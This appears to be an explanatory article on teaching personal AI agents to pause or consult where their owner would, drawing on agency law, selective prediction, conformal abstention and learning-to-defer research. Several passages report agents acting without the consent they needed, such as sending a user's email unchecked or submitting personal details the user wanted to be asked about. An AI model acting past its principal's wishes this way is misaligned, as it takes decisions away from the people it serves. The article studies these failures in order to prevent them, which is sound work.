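# Teaching AI agents to hesitate where the person they act for would

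## What it means to hesitate where someone else would

A personal AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks for one person through that person's own accounts. It reads and sends mail, moves appointments, fills in forms and pays bills. The agent needs a rule for when to stop and consult its owner, and a common one is based on the type of action. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Muse requests permission before steps such as sending a message or making a purchase. Researchers have begun to ask whether an agent could learn, more specifically, which situations would make its owner hesitate, and stop in those.

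Suppose Maya and Tom give their agents the same access to mail, calendar and payments. Maya would pause before sending her sister a message about their father's care, ask her accountant before filing a tax form, and refuse if a cousin wrote to borrow money. Tom would send the family message at once and lend the cousin the money, but he would pause over a work email. An agent that stops before every message interrupts Tom unnecessarily when he writes to his family, while one that never stops sends the message to Maya's sister before Maya has checked it.

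### Principal and agent

Maya and Tom are principals, the people on whose behalf an agent acts. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) describes a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. It is doubtful that a program can consent to anything, so the legal duties do not simply carry over to software, but the legal test of authority is still a useful model. An agent has authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wishes the act. The authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Both parts of the test depend on the principal's wishes, so even a harmless act fails the test if the principal does not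 want it.

The law on powers of attorney, under which one person manages another's affairs, goes further. Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, explains the order of duties in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for American states. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. Lawyers call the first standard "substituted judgment". Utah's statute, in the text FindLaw lists as current in January 2025, sets the same order.

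Whitton illustrates the difficulty with a client named Douglas, who appoints his wife as agent and his elder son as her successor. The wife can rely on years of shared decisions, so Douglas's lawyer doesn't write down his expectations. Listing every case that might come up would be impractical and would limit what she could do. The son has no such history, and his parents have kept their financial decisions from him, so he has little way of knowing what his father expects. A new AI agent also has no history of shared decisions with the person it acts for.

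### Three forms of hesitation

From here on, "hesitating" means not going straight ahead with an action. It takes three forms, and each requires something different of the agent.

Maya would pause to think about the message to her sister, so her agent should hold the draft, show it to her and wait. She would seek advice on the tax form, and asking her about it will not help if she does not know the answer either. The agent should send the form to her accountant if it has permission, or suggest that she consult the accountant before it files anything. Maya would refuse the cousin, so her agent should decline and tell her that it has, giving her the chance to reverse the decision.

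Refusal in this personal sense differs from a safety refusal, though the two are easy to confuse. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a small guard model that sorts every action an agent proposes into execute, ask or refuse. Their "refuse" covers actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intends. Lending money to a cousin is not such an action. Maya would refuse, so her agent should too, but Tom's agent should make the loan.

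### The quantity to learn

The target of learning is a probability:

q_u(x) = P(principal u would hesitate, given situation x)

The subscript u identifies the person who might hesitate. The situation x includes whatever is relevant to the choice, such as the action, the recipient, the sum of money, the date, and whether the matter belongs to work or family. For the message about the father's care, q might be 0.9 for Maya and 0.05 for Tom (invented numbers). If each case counts under only one form of hesitation, q is the sum of the probabilities of thinking, seeking advice and refusing. An agent also needs these separate probabilities to choose what to do once it has stopped.

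*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related notation in MemPABench, a test of how well agents remember how a person wants to be helped. It indexes each preference by user, context, attribute and time. One attribute is the level of autonomy. At its strictest setting, the agent asks before each draft, record change and outward action; at its loosest, it does all of these alone and reports afterwards. A user may let the agent act alone at work but want to confirm a message to family, and after one message goes out too early, may want to confirm similar ones from then on. The benchmark has four simulated users, modelled on characters from two American sitcoms, and 14 attributes, giving 56 user-attribute pairs. In 18 of these, the setting at work differed from the setting in private life. The characters are scripted, so this count doesn't show how common such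 differences are among real people, but it does show why x has to include the context. An agent that knew only that it was handling email for Tom would use the wrong setting for either his work or his family.

Who wrote the words also belongs in x. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for tasks that included drafting and sending an email to a professor. Afterwards all 20 objected that the email had gone out without a check, although most thought the text adequate or good. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but had still expected it to stop before the last step. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with the fact that the agent acted, rather than with how well it acted. Someone who sends her own emails without a second look may want to read the ones a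 program writes in her name, so q can be higher for an email the agent wrote than for one she typed herself.

### Missed and needless pauses

Setting what the agent does against what its principal would have done gives four outcomes.

| | Principal would have gone ahead | Principal would have hesitated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | Correct action | Missed pause |
| Agent pauses | Needless pause | Correct pause |

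The missed-pause rate is how often the agent acts when the principal would have hesitated, and the needless-pause rate is how often it stops when the principal would have gone ahead. Chen and colleagues measure nearly the same pair as "under-ask" and "over-ask" rates, but they compare the agent's choices with labels that two language models produced and the researchers checked, rather than with an actual principal's judgment. Their results show that either rate can mislead on its own. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in only 3.7% of the cases where it should have acted, but it went ahead in 57.8% of the cases where it should have asked.

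The two errors are not equally serious. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work and found 6,623. "Under-escalation", where an agent takes a consequential step without asking, made up 4.2% of them, and its inverse, "over-escalation", 1.2%. Those shares are a poor measure of how often either error happens, since people post about what angers them. A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, in which 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, is more informative. They rated the severity of over-escalation 1.93 out of 5, and placed under-escalation among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. Under-escalation is harder to notice because the principal sees every needless question but may not learn that the agent failed to ask until the sister writes back.

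An agent should ask the necessary questions rather than simply ask more. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested agents on simulated bookings in which the user's instructions determine exactly which questions are necessary. A simple rule-based program that asked before every step served the user faithfully in every booking, but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions each time. A second program asked only the necessary questions and did just as well. Real models did not match either program. Qwen3.5-2B asked 2.84 unnecessary questions per booking but only 23% of the necessary ones, partly because it kept repeating itself. Across 17 models, the more faithful ones asked fewer unnecessary questions. Needless pauses also cause harm because people who have to approve too much stop paying attention (approval fatigue).

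### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An agent might stop because it is unsure of the facts, because the action would be dangerous for anyone, or because the person it acts for would hesitate. People conflate these reasons because they often coincide. Here are three cases where only some of these reasons apply.

| Case | Is the agent unsure of the facts? | Is the action dangerous for anyone? | Would this person hesitate? |
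|---|---|---|---|
| Tom wants a table for lunch, and the agent cannot tell which of two nearby branches he means. He would take either. | Yes | No | No |
| Tom's agent is about to email his bank password to a flatmate, as Tom has often done himself. | No | Yes | No |
| Maya's agent has a message to her sister ready, polite and correct in every detail. | No | No | Yes |

Much work on when agents should ask deals with doubt about facts. For example, *When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* considers an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search again or ask a person. It derives a best policy with two thresholds on the number of failed searches, and considers the person only as someone who may or may not be free to answer. Confidence thresholds, which stop a model when its own score is low, also deal with doubt about facts. None of these methods would hold back Maya's message,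 since no search has failed and no fact is missing.

The most common breach of the user's instructions in Liu's bookings was submitting a personal detail that the user had asked to be consulted about, which happened in 22% of the ordinary bookings. In 97.9% of these breaches, the service needed the detail, so the agent had the right information for the right form and lacked only the user's consent. When Liu prompted two of the models to ask when unsure, faithfulness rose by 3 and 4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues' scheme has separate attributes for how an agent should obtain missing information and what it may do without approval. A user might, for example, want an agent to guess small facts but never send anything the user hasn't seen.

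Danger is no better a guide to when a particular person would hesitate. Pochampally and colleagues asked their students, after each task, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email to the professor scored 4.65 out of 5. Checking which version of a graded assignment to hand in, which the researchers had marked as the highest-stakes task, scored 2.40. The researchers say the comparison is not clean, because the email reached another person and could not be unsent, while the file check left the last step to the student. Still, high stakes were not enough to make people want a pause. The students largely agreed about the email (the standard deviation was 0.81, somewhat reduced because scores were near the top of the scale), so a fixed rule such as "always show me outgoing mail" would have suited most of them. On the other four tasks the standard deviation ran from 1.27 to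 1.47, which is wide for a five-point scale. A fixed rule for those tasks is bound to annoy some people and fail others, so knowing the individual helps most there.

The same applies to financial decisions that aren't dangerous in the ordinary sense. Wu and colleagues describe a planned share purchase that is fine for one owner but would take another over their chosen risk limit. The second owner's agent should pause the order, even though it was told to buy.

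An agent still needs an answer to all three questions. It shouldn't email Tom's bank password just because Tom is relaxed about it, and a guard against plainly dangerous acts can be the same for everyone. Only the question about the person needs evidence about that person.

### Two conditions for success

The principal's hesitation must be regular enough to predict before an agent can hesitate in the same places. Suppose Maya paused over half of her messages to her sister, and nothing in the situation separated that half from the rest. Then q, the probability that she pauses, would be 0.5, and any prediction would be wrong half the time. In a situation x, no model can have an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q. Adding detail to x, such as the topic of the message, can lower this limit if Maya pauses over messages about their father and never over those about holidays.

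A description of a person cannot replace a record of what they do. Li and colleagues gave a language model written profiles of their four users, with the names changed, and had it guess each user's 28 settings. It got 46.4% right, compared with 45.2% for chance. Their benchmark does not measure how regular real people are, because it was designed so that each user's settings stay the same apart from five planned changes. Measuring that requires records of real choices.

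The agent must also act on the prediction, and current models often fail to. When Li and colleagues put the correct setting directly into the prompt, the models chose it almost every time but did not always behave accordingly. Two of the settings they handled worst concerned asking the user for missing information; the models mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. In one set of bookings in Liu's study, the agent had nothing to predict, because its notes said that the user was not yet sure about a particular requirement and wanted to be asked before the agent booked. Across the 17 models, agents asked in 46% of those bookings.

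## Stopping when the model itself is unsure

The simplest way to make an agent stop is to let it act only when its model is confident. This method needs no information about the person the agent acts for. If the model were unsure about the same things as that person, the agent could hesitate where they would. Several studies have tested a version of this idea by comparing how unsure models and people are about the same questions.

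### A predictor, a score and a threshold

Selective prediction means predicting only where a confidence score passes a threshold, and abstaining elsewhere. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes its parts. A predictor f produces an answer for every case x. A second function, the score s(x), is higher the more likely that answer is to be right. The system then compares the score with a threshold τ:

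output = f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain

Abstaining leaves open who decides instead, a question that research on learning to defer takes up.

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers by itself, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising τ lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) mean little without each other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Out of all questions, the first answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model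 is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. A fair test compares the models' risk at the same coverage.

If a system answers a fixed share of questions (its coverage), only the order of its confidence scores determines which ones it answers. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Common calibration methods adjust all the scores with one increasing function, which leaves their order unchanged, and Rabanser proves that such a correction cannot repair a bad ranking. A system that withholds the least confident fifth of its answers will withhold the same fifth after calibration.

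### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 where to put the threshold, by giving each outcome a cost. A right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability of the most likely answer. That answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected costs are:

answering: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

abstaining: c

Abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering when 1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c. Any other answer has a probability lower than p and therefore a higher expected loss, so the system never has a reason to give its second choice.

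If c = 0.1, an interruption is a tenth as bad as a mistake, and the threshold is 0.9. With p = 0.97, the expected loss from answering is 0.03, so the system should answer. With p = 0.7, it is 0.3, three times the loss from stopping, so the system should stop. If the loss from a mistake is L instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L, so the system needs 99% confidence to answer when a mistake is a hundred times as bad as an interruption.

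The system does not need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, knowing that p is above 0.8 is enough, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The rule minimizes expected loss using the agent's own estimates of losses and probabilities, which can be wrong. If Tom's agent gives the more likely of the two lunch branches a probability of 0.7, then under the rule it should ask when c = 0.1. But Tom would take either branch, so a wrong guess would do him no harm.

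### How language models get a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score of how sure the model is that takes the least compute is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. Zhang and colleagues compare this score with three others.

In the P(True) method, researchers show the model its own answer in a fresh prompt and ask whether it is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" rather than "False". Another method, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Researchers draw ten more answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. The entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and a split of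 five and five gives 0.69. Lower entropy means higher confidence. The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, found that such self-reports are the most common method in the literature. They look less reliable when a model works as an agent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

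Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence scores for each step do not guarantee an accurate score for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps and correctly gives each a 90% chance of success. The task will succeed 90% of the time if the two steps always fail together, but only 80% if they never do.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use data to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate, which a threshold picked by hand does not. In the classic version, the system takes cases with known answers and measures how badly each true answer fits the model's predictions. It then finds the level that, say, 90% of these misfit scores stay below. For a new case, it returns every answer whose score is below that level. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones, this set contains the true answer with a probability of at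 least 90%. This holds even for a poor model, which returns larger sets.

Conformal abstention instead limits the risk so that at most a chosen share α of the answers given are wrong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, note that earlier guarantees of this sort assume that cases come from a fixed source and that true answers are available. Neither holds for a personal agent, since its tasks change and its principal mostly just reacts to what it did. Their method, ExAUL, learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It keeps a weight for each of many possible score thresholds, draws one threshold each round and moves weight away from those that do badly. One reaction can inform many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 gets a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.8 would have let it through, so all of them are assigned the same loss.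 Over T rounds, the expected amount by which the error rate exceeds α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on factual questions and on conversations between two models, but the mathematics doesn't require errors to be factual. Maya could give a thumbs-down whenever her agent acted but should have asked her first, and the guarantee would then limit the share of its actions that were mistakes of this kind.

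This guarantee is attractive but would not be enough, because it limits only the average rate of missed pauses over all actions. If α is 5% and the agent acts 1,000 times, it may miss 50 pauses, and those could include all 20 messages it sent to Maya's sister. The guarantee is also useful only if the model's confidence helps predict which tasks Maya would hesitate over. Suppose she would hesitate over 15% of her agent's tasks and the model's confidence has no relation to which ones. Then about 15% of the agent's actions will be missed pauses at any threshold, and it can keep to 5% only by hardly acting.

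### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decline questions on its own. In a method called TruthRL, the model earns +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model trained this way makes fewer errors than the same model without this training that uses a threshold to decide when to abstain, when both answer the same share of questions. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues asked where the improvement comes from.

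At a fixed coverage, a model can reduce errors only by giving better answers or withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and must withhold 30 answers. If 24 of those 30 are wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers it gives, a risk of 23%. Now suppose training corrects four of the 40 wrong answers, and 24 of the 30 withheld answers are still wrong. Then 12 errors remain and the risk falls to 17%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

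The researchers made this calculation for three models on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.29% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the untrained model had got wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.64%, for a threshold on semantic entropy, which involved no training, and 59.47% for average log-probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its answers, with a net gain of about five right answers for every hundred it gave.

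They then trained models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a confidence score afterwards. With a probe as the score, this method had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, so the result may not carry over to large models working as agents. It does suggest that a good confidence score can supply most of what a model learns about when to stop from being trained to abstain.

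A developer can also adjust a separate threshold. The researchers trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A developer who built abstention into an agent this way could not easily make it ask Maya more often than it asks Tom.

### Do models doubt where people do?

All these methods are meant to help the model be right. Whether a model's uncertainty resembles people's is a separate question, and Moore, Watson and colleagues made what they describe as the first direct comparison. They chose 38 Pew Research Center survey questions that have no correct answer, so that differences in knowledge could not explain the results. They treated people as more uncertain about a question when their answers were more evenly spread, and measured the models' uncertainty in eight ways. In larger models, some of these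 measures, notably the entropy over the ten most likely tokens, were closer to the human pattern, while others were further from it.

In a follow-up with far more data, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) put 2,998 survey questions to ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. Several entropy measures correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or more in every model, which is the strongest question-by-question result in favour of the idea. However, the models' top choice matched the most popular human answer in only 27% to 43% of cases, where guessing would give about 26.5%, and their ranking of the options was no closer to people's than a random order. So a model's uncertainty can be a fair guide to how divided people are even when its answers are a poor guide to what they prefer. The number of options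 may account for part of the correlation, because a longer list gives both people and models more room to spread their answers.

The broadest study, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. It tested 30 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of questions that people had also answered, and found a weak to moderate link between human and model uncertainty. The link was clearest on 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, inconsistent on 504 reading-comprehension questions and very weak on 8,724 opinion questions in the style of a television quiz. It almost disappeared when the models had to answer the general-knowledge questions in their own words. Larger models did no better than small ones.

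In that study, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows requests, weakened the link on nearly every measure. This is a problem for personal agents, which run on models tuned this way. The study also found that on the open-ended questions, the models' confidence was a good guide to whether they were right but had almost no relation to how long people took to answer. A model's confidence can therefore be well calibrated without showing what makes people hesitate.

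Tasks that call for judgment give similarly low figures. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The correlations between the spread of those labels and the spread among human annotators ran from 0.20 to 0.24. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people and 13 models whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and then asked the same about the photograph the caption described. The median correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs.

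A correlation of 0.2 between a model's uncertainty and its principal's hesitation is of little practical use. Suppose a principal hesitates over a fifth of her cases, and her agent stops at the fifth where its model is least certain. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the agent catches about 28% of her hesitations, compared with 20% if it stopped at random. With a correlation of 0.5, it would still catch only about 44%.

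Inoshita and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, trained on human emotion labels. It reached 0.47, twice the large models' figure. RoBERTa's result would be inflated if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data, but the gap is wide. The large models did best on emotions that people name outright, such as gratitude, and worst on those that readers have to infer, such as approval. Hesitation probably has to be inferred too, since a message to a sister rarely contains a word that marks it as delicate.

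### Groups and individuals

Correlations are higher when researchers average over many people. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people to judge pairs of invented social media posts and pick the one more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs. Davidson compared the time each person took with the length of the model's reasoning. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

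When decisions were grouped by the type of language in the two posts, the average times and reasoning lengths correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions the correlation was 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length accounted for less than 4% of the variation in people's times. Some of that variation is noise, such as a slow reader or a ringing phone. Averaging removes this noise, but it also removes the differences between people, which a personal agent needs. Reasoning length could help a moderation team identify the kinds of posts that most people find hard, but it would be a poor predictor of whether Maya will slow down over this post.

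Most of the other studies measure disagreement, which is different from hesitation. If half of a group would send a message at once and the other half would always hold it back, the group is as divided as it can be, but nobody in it is unsure. Riedler and colleagues found that annotators were fairly sure of themselves even when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence was 5.39 for captions on which all five agreed and 4.67 for those on which they split three to two.

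In 2026, Moore and colleagues tried to separate disagreement within a group from an individual's uncertainty. They measured the first by the spread of people's answers and the second by average response time, then trained simple regressions to predict each measure from the models' internal activations. The group measure was easier to predict in nearly every model. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation with it reached about 0.6, against 0.32 for the best score from the model's output. The activations therefore contain more information about human uncertainty than the models' answers do, but most of it concerns how a population divides. Even the "individual" measure was an average over everyone who answered the question, and none of these studies followed one person across many decisions.

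Models also resemble people least when people are most divided or undecided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models' verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas come close to human ones when most people agree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. People chose against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. That comparison is not quite fair, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people. This objection applies less to the study's second finding, that the models rarely chose an undecided option, such as flipping a coin, although people were often undecided. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

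### Certain of the facts

Maya's message to her sister shows why better confidence scores would not make the agent hesitate where she would. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts the probability that everything in the message is correct at 0.99, so that 99 of every 100 such messages are correct. The expected loss from sending is 0.01, which is below c = 0.1, so under Chow's rule the agent sends the message. But the probability that Maya would hesitate was 0.9. Over 100 messages like this one, the agent would make one factual error and miss about 90 pauses.

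The model has judged its own reliability correctly. Maya might pause because her sister took the last message like this badly, or because she would rather call. These reasons don't make the message less accurate, so they don't lower the confidence score.

Raising the threshold to 0.995 would make Maya's agent stop before sending the message, but also before every other task scoring below 0.995, including many over which she would never hesitate. Suppose Maya sends a certain work email without a second look but pauses over the family message, while Tom does the reverse. Maya's agent can stop at the right place only if the family message scores lower than the work email, and Tom's only if it scores higher. Each person's threshold changes how often their agent stops, but a shared score ranks the tasks in the same order for both, so no choice of thresholds can serve them both.

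Selective prediction is still useful when the prediction is about the person. An agent may be unsure whether Maya would allow an action, especially if it has seen few of her decisions, and it can then ask her instead of guessing.

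## Learning when to hand a decision to a person

Selective prediction ignores who will decide the cases a model leaves, though that person may be better or worse at them than the model. Learning to defer trains a system to hand over a case when it predicts that a person would decide it better, so the system has to learn what a particular person is good at. This is closer to what a personal agent needs, but a person can be good at a decision and still hesitate over it.

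### One loss for the model and the person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass a case to a doctor. Suppose the model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment. A confidence threshold would send all of these to the doctor, but if the doctor recognises them even less often, the patients are better off with the model's diagnosis.

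The system has two parts. A predictor h gives an answer h(x) to every case x, and a rejector r decides whose answer counts: the model's if r(x) = 0, the person's if r(x) = 1. Let y be the right answer and m the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss in the form that later papers use:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

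The term 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over cases. The loss is therefore the error rate of the model and the person together.

The best rule follows from comparing the two error rates for a single case. The model's most likely answer is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x), and the person's answer with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). So the system should

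defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7. The system should defer to a doctor who gets such cases right 80% of the time but use the model's answer if the doctor gets only 60% right, even though the model's confidence is the same in both situations.

Many versions of learning to defer add a penalty for consulting the person. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as the person's error times a weight, plus a fixed penalty β. With a weight of 1, the system defers only if the probability that the person is right, P(m = y | x), is at least the model's top probability plus β. Madras and colleagues proved that when the person's loss is the same in every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention, the problem that Chow's rule solves.

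Records of real decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the people. In one test, a model predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated person was a second neural network that was also given data on whether a defendant had reoffended violently. It made errors in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the model. The researchers then made the simulated person inconsistent by flipping 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring system learned to hand over more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones, and the best versions were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone.

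### Training with a surrogate loss

This loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors, and a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. The training procedure then has no indication of which changes would reduce the loss. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. For a question with K answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a standard function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. Let s_y be the share of the right answer and s_d the share of deferral. The loss on one training example is

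−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_d

The first term pushes up the share given to the right answer. The second pushes up the share given to deferral, but only on examples the person got right. The trained system defers whenever deferral has the largest share.

A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of models that brings it to its minimum also brings the real loss to its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent by working out the shares at its minimum. Each answer's share is P(y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)), and deferral's is P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the person is right with probability 0.8. The shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers. If the person is right with probability 0.6, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the model answers. For any given input, all the shares have the same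 denominator, so the largest belongs to the option most likely to be right, as the optimal rule requires.

Consistency describes a surrogate's behavior with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts a later finding that this surrogate can fail when learning is limited to a restricted set of models, even if one of them would make no errors. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add that a consistent loss can still use the available data poorly.

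Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Crowdworkers gave each photograph about 50 labels, and the researchers simulated an average annotator by drawing from these. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% on cats. The system reached 96.3% accuracy. A baseline that trained the model and the estimate of the annotator separately, then compared their confidence, reached 95.1%.

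The improvement required many more handovers. The new system passed 48% of the photographs to the annotator, compared with 21% for the baseline, because the loss did not penalize asking. A personal agent that behaved like this would interrupt its principal on nearly half of her tasks to gain about one percentage point in accuracy.

### Adapting to a new person

A system built for one doctor makes the wrong handovers when another doctor takes over the shift, and the same would be true of an agent built for Maya and given to Tom. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, trained a single system that adapts to people it has never met. The optimal rule now depends on the person u:

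defer if P(m = y | x, u) ≥ max P(y | x)

The system learns about a person from a context set, a small sample of that person's past decisions. Each entry contains a case, the right answer and the person's answer. The researchers used 50 entries for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. A neural network converts each entry into a list of numbers and averages the lists into one description of the person. The rejector takes this description and the new case as inputs. A second version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. If the new photograph shows a car, the description depends mostly on how well this person has labelled cars.

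Tailor and colleagues compared this adaptive system with a pooled model, which learns how accurate people are on average and applies that average to everyone. In a simulation with three experts, who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, the pooled model handed the same cases to each of them. It therefore deferred to the worst expert too often, and it kept some cases that it should have given to the best expert, even though it could only guess at them. The adaptive system never deferred to the worst expert and gave the best one all the hard cases.

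They then tested the system on image recognition, using artificial experts who were perfect on a few categories and less reliable on the rest. The system trained with ten experts and was tested with five of them and five new ones. Its advantage over the pooled model grew as the experts' strengths became more different.

Training such a system still takes many labels from many people. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced the number people had to provide by generating most of the labels. They trained a network to predict, from a context set, whether a given expert would label a given image correctly. If it predicted a correct label, they filled in the true category; otherwise, they filled in a random wrong one. They then trained a deferral system like Tailor and colleagues' on the completed data. The table shows the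 accuracy of the whole system on photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Dataset | Real labels per expert | Model alone | With a pooled model of the experts | Adapted to each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| GTSRB | 86 | 74.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

Adapting to the individual added between 1.4 and 3.3 percentage points over the pooled model. The adaptation mattered more when the experts were weaker. With experts who knew only five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the pooled model made the system 3.8 points less accurate than the classifier alone, while the adapted version made it 4.4 points more accurate.

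These experts were also artificial. Each was always right on some categories and always wrong on the others, and Ramgolam and colleagues say their method needs this kind of regularity in its first few labels. Real people are less consistent, but the result does show that a hundred decisions can be enough to describe a person whose behaviour follows a simple pattern.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a deferral rule that needs no training. The rule uses conformal prediction to find ambiguous cases and sends each one to the most suitable of several experts. This reduced the number of expert labels by up to 91.3%.

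### Accuracy and hesitation come apart

All of these systems defer to get more answers right. Suppose Maya's agent is 80% sure that a receipt belongs under travel, and Maya would classify it correctly 95% of the time. Under the optimal rule, the agent hands her the receipt, since this reduces the chance of an error from 20% to 5%. But Maya would have filed this receipt, like her others, without hesitating.

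Suppose the agent is choosing between two electricity contracts and is 75% sure which is cheaper. Maya picks the cheaper contract only 60% of the time, so under the rule the agent signs. She would have hesitated, because the contract binds her for a year and she wants to read the terms first.

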